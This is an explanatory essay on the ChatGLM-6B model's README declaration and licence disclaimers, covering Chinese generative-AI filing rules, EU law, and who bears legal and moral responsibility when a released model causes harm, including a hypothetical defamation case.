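The licence forbids some uses of the weights. In two paragraphs near the top of the Chinese README, the developers also ask people not to do harm with the model, and refuse to accept responsibility if they do. A condition, a request and a refusal of responsibility have different effects, as they would if someone lent out a car. A borrower who ignores the request "please don't drive drunk" has broken no agreement, but one who ignores the condition "you may have it only if you stay sober" has lost permission to drive. Saying "I'm not paying if you crash" doesn't restrict the borrower at all, and it can't bind a pedestrian who never heard it.

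### The declaration, sentence by sentence

The wording explained here comes from a copy of the Chinese README from mid-2024 or later. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University use almost the same text in the README for ChatGLM3, their October 2023 model.

The developers begin the declaration by saying that the release is meant to advance large-model technology together with the open-source community. They then "earnestly request" (恳请) that everyone obey the open-source licence. They also ask people not to use the model, the code or anything derived from them for purposes that might harm the state and society (国家和社会), or for any service that has not gone through a security assessment and filing (安全评估和备案).

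恳请 is a word for asking a favour, which is odd in the part about the licence, since users have to obey the licence anyway. In the mid-2023 copy of THUDM's Chinese README, the paragraph containing this appeal links to the Model License, so "open-source licence" here means the Model License, which bans military use.

The request mentions the state and society but not individuals, whom the licence also protects. Unlike the request, the licence has no provision on assessment and filing, although its ban on illegal purposes probably covers a service that hasn't made a filing Chinese law requires. Read literally, the request would also rule out a public chatbot in Brazil, where no such filing exists, but the developers presumably had only China in mind.

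The team then states that it has so far built no application on ChatGLM-6B, whether for the web, Android, iOS or Windows. It gives no reason. The statement would help a user who came across an app with "ChatGLM" in its name, or the team if an official asked who was running an unfiled service, but both explanations are guesses.

The denial also covers less than it seems to. The team ran a larger ChatGLM on its own website, and the ChatGLM-6B repository includes a small web demo. The Chinese README explains that changing `share=False` to `share=True` in the demo opens it to the public internet. It gives no reminder about assessment or filing at that point, even though the change would turn the demo into a public service.

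In the second paragraph, the developers first assure readers that they did their best at every stage of training to keep the data lawful and accurate, which outsiders have to take on trust. They then say they do not guarantee accurate answers because the model is small, chance affects its output, and users can easily mislead it. The point about chance is weak. A chat model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, but the user can turn that off, and a model that has learned something false will then repeat it every time.

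The project refuses to accept the risks and responsibility arising from data security problems, from "public-opinion risk" (舆情风险), and from anyone misleading, abusing, spreading or improperly using the model. In Chinese administration, public-opinion risk means the danger that something online will set off public anger or a politically sensitive argument. The list includes "spreading" even though the developers put the model online so that people would spread it.

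### When the developers added it, and who could read it

The declaration's exact date is unknown. The earliest copy that contains it is THUDM's mid-2023 Chinese README. The newest entry in that copy is from 25 June 2023, and it lacks the 25 July entry found in later copies, so the declaration was in place by late July. It could be as old as the release on 14 March, but no copy of the Chinese README from that month confirms this. The copy of THUDM's repository with file dates of 13 and 14 March does not help date the declaration, because its introductory text is the model card.

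THUDM's English README has neither the appeal nor the refusal, even in a copy from 25 July or later. Both the Chinese and English READMEs have a paragraph allowing free commercial use after a questionnaire. In the later Chinese text, the next passage is the appeal, which asks readers to stay away from unassessed services, while in the English text the next line is a link to an online chat demo of the model, under another user's name on Hugging Face.

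### What Chinese law requires, and of whom

China had required security assessments since 2018 for online services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. From March 2022, operators of recommendation algorithms with that power also had to file details of the algorithms. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force from 10 January 2023, applied similar duties to services that generate text, images or sound. The declaration's phrase about assessment and filing could therefore date from any point after the release.

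On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have required anyone offering such a service to the public in China to complete an assessment and a filing first, and would have held them responsible for the output as its producer. The final Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, keep the producer's responsibility but require assessment and filing only for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The only evidence that the draft prompted the declaration is their shared vocabulary.

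Both texts cover providers of a service, including those who offer it through an API, but neither mentions publishing weights. On a natural reading, a shop that runs ChatGLM-6B in a chat window on its website is a provider, but Tsinghua and Zhipu did not become providers by releasing the model for download. The best argument against this reading is that the Deep Synthesis Provisions also impose duties, including filing, on a service's "technical supporters". A publisher of weights might count as one, though it usually has no dealings with the service and may not know that it exists.

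Later practice has put most of the compliance work on whoever runs the service. Under TC260-003, technical guidance from February 2024, providers who build on someone else's foundation model should use one that has completed filing. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024. Another 105 applications had registered with a local office that year, a shorter route open to products that directly call a filed model. A company that retrains ChatGLM-6B on its own records has probably done more than call it, so it would need the full filing. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI, but it sets tasks for the state, such as supporting research and monitoring risks, and creates no specific duty for people who publish weights.

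The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the model is a free download. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. An open-source licence exempts them from some technical documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

ChatGLM-6B would probably fall outside these rules because it is small. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training ChatGLM-6B took 6 × 6.2 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A model above the threshold released on ChatGLM-6B's original non-commercial terms would not get the open-source relief, since the guidelines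 exclude research-only licences.

### "As is"

The licence contains the refusal with the most legal force. The ChatGLM-6B Model Team supply the weights "as is" and disclaim every warranty, naming merchantability (a promise that goods are of ordinary saleable quality), fitness for a particular purpose (that they will do the job the buyer has in mind) and noninfringement (that using them won't violate anyone else's rights). Noninfringement matters most here, because a company can't inspect the training text for copyrighted books and has no assurance from the developers that it contains none.

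The same clause frees "the authors or copyright holders" from liability for any claim, with no exception. The next clause repeats much of this in more qualified terms. It excludes the licensor's liability "to you" for direct and indirect losses, even if the licensor had been warned that they might occur, but only as far as the law allows.

Under Article 506 of China's Civil Code, a contract term cannot excuse one party for physically injuring the other, or for causing the other's property loss deliberately or through gross negligence. This limit applies whether or not a licence mentions it, so the exception gives users no new rights. It mainly protects the clause from a court that might otherwise strike it down as too broad.

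The more important phrase is "to you", which means the person who took the licence and so doesn't include a stranger harmed by the model. The README's refusal of responsibility is even weaker as a contract term, because the licence doesn't refer to the README and nobody has to accept the README before downloading the model. The refusal could still help the developers in court as evidence that they warned people.

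### Warning people and letting go

Put together, the documents suggest an argument: we warned people, we cannot control what they do with the model, so we are not responsible.

The claim to have warned people is true for readers of the Chinese README, at least from mid-2023, but close to false for anyone who read only the English README or the model card. Warnings do matter in Chinese courts. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a user whom a chatbot had misinformed about a university. The court held that the user had to prove fault, and it gave weight to the operator's prominent notices that answers could be wrong and to its technical efforts to make them more reliable. But those notices appeared in the app itself, whereas people who chat with a bot built on ChatGLM-6B have no reason to open its README.

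A warning also helps only people who can act on it. Some responsibility can fairly pass to a company that reads the warning and launches a bot anyway. But a pensioner who receives a machine-written scam message was never warned, and a warning would not have let her do anything about the model.

The developers can't control the model now, but they chose to give up that control. Someone who lets go of a boulder at the top of a hill can't control it either, but is still responsible for letting go. A defender of the team would answer that a scam, unlike a rolling boulder, depends on another person's decision. The scammer chose to commit a crime, and both law and common sense put most of the blame on the scammer.

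That answer is right about most of the blame, but another person's choice is less of an excuse when it was predictable, and the team had named fraud, propaganda and harassment in its 2022 paper on GLM-130B. The defender can reply that telephone makers can predict telephone fraud, and nobody thinks they should stop making telephones. So foresight alone can't settle the question, and the precautions the team could reasonably have taken matter more. Withholding the weights would have set researchers back a lot just to keep a weak model from people who could find others, whereas translating two paragraphs and copying them to the model card would have taken an afternoon.

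Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only for legal responsibility. As a prediction about lawsuits it is mostly sound, because the licence binds users, and a stranger would have to prove that the developers were at fault and that their fault caused the harm. But the developers can still bear some moral responsibility when a scammer bears much of it, and they can't remove their share by disclaiming it. A user can agree to give up a legal claim, but whether the developers deserve blame depends on what they did, including how well they warned people. They deserve a little, mainly for how they treated readers of English.

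### A bot that defames a dentist

Suppose a company in Hangzhou fine-tunes ChatGLM-6B and puts it on a public website that recommends local services. A visitor asks about a dentist, and the bot falsely replies that she lost her licence for insurance fraud. Other visitors get the same answer, her bookings fall, and she sues.

Her best claim is against the company. The Civil Code protects her reputation, and the Interim Measures make the company responsible, as a content producer, for what its bot generates. She would still probably have to show fault. That would be easy if she had complained and the company had done nothing, because the Measures require providers to handle complaints and to stop illegal output when they find it. A skipped filing, if one was required, would also make the company look careless, though it would not prove defamation. Pointing to the README wouldn't help the company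 much, because the developers' warning there that the model gets facts wrong was a reason to test the bot on questions about real people before launch.

The company might then try to recover its losses from the developers, but the licence excludes claims by "you", the licensee, which here is the company. To overcome that exclusion, the company would need to prove something like gross negligence, which is hard to do against a team that gave the model away and published its weaknesses in the company's own language.

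The dentist could sue the developers directly, and the licence would not stop her, since she never agreed to it. But she would have to name something they should have done differently. They could hardly have checked the model's output about every dentist in China, and the company's retraining may have introduced the error. Her case would be stronger if she had told them about the falsehood before they released version 1.1 and they had ignored her. Even then, the company might have kept using its old copy.

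The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would give her little more help in court. It bars suppliers from using contracts to avoid liability to people their products injure, but it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not harm to reputation. It also does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

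### What became of the appeal

The developers partly closed the language gap with the next model, ChatGLM2-6B. Its English README on GitHub includes a refusal of responsibility, but its Hugging Face model card has only a note on licences, in both languages, so someone who goes directly to Hugging Face for the weights still doesn't see the appeal against harmful use.

The developers also published the appeal in English for ChatGLM3, but the wording is not very clear. They translated 协议, which can mean "licence" or "protocol", as "protocol", so English readers are told to comply with an "open-source protocol" and may not realise that this is the licence.

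The Chinese text changed in two small ways. ChatGLM-6B's declaration warns that users can easily mislead the model and refers readers to the list of limitations for details. The ChatGLM3 version repeats the warning without the reference, and its README has no such list. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University also narrowed the denial about apps, from those based on "ChatGLM-6B" to those based on "the ChatGLM3 open-source model". The narrower wording was useful because Zhipu had by then released its own chat app, Qingyan, which opened to the public on 31 August 2023.

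In July 2025 the company released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, which contains no appeal against harmful use and does not forbid any use. Its "as is" clause is worded almost the same as ChatGLM-6B's.
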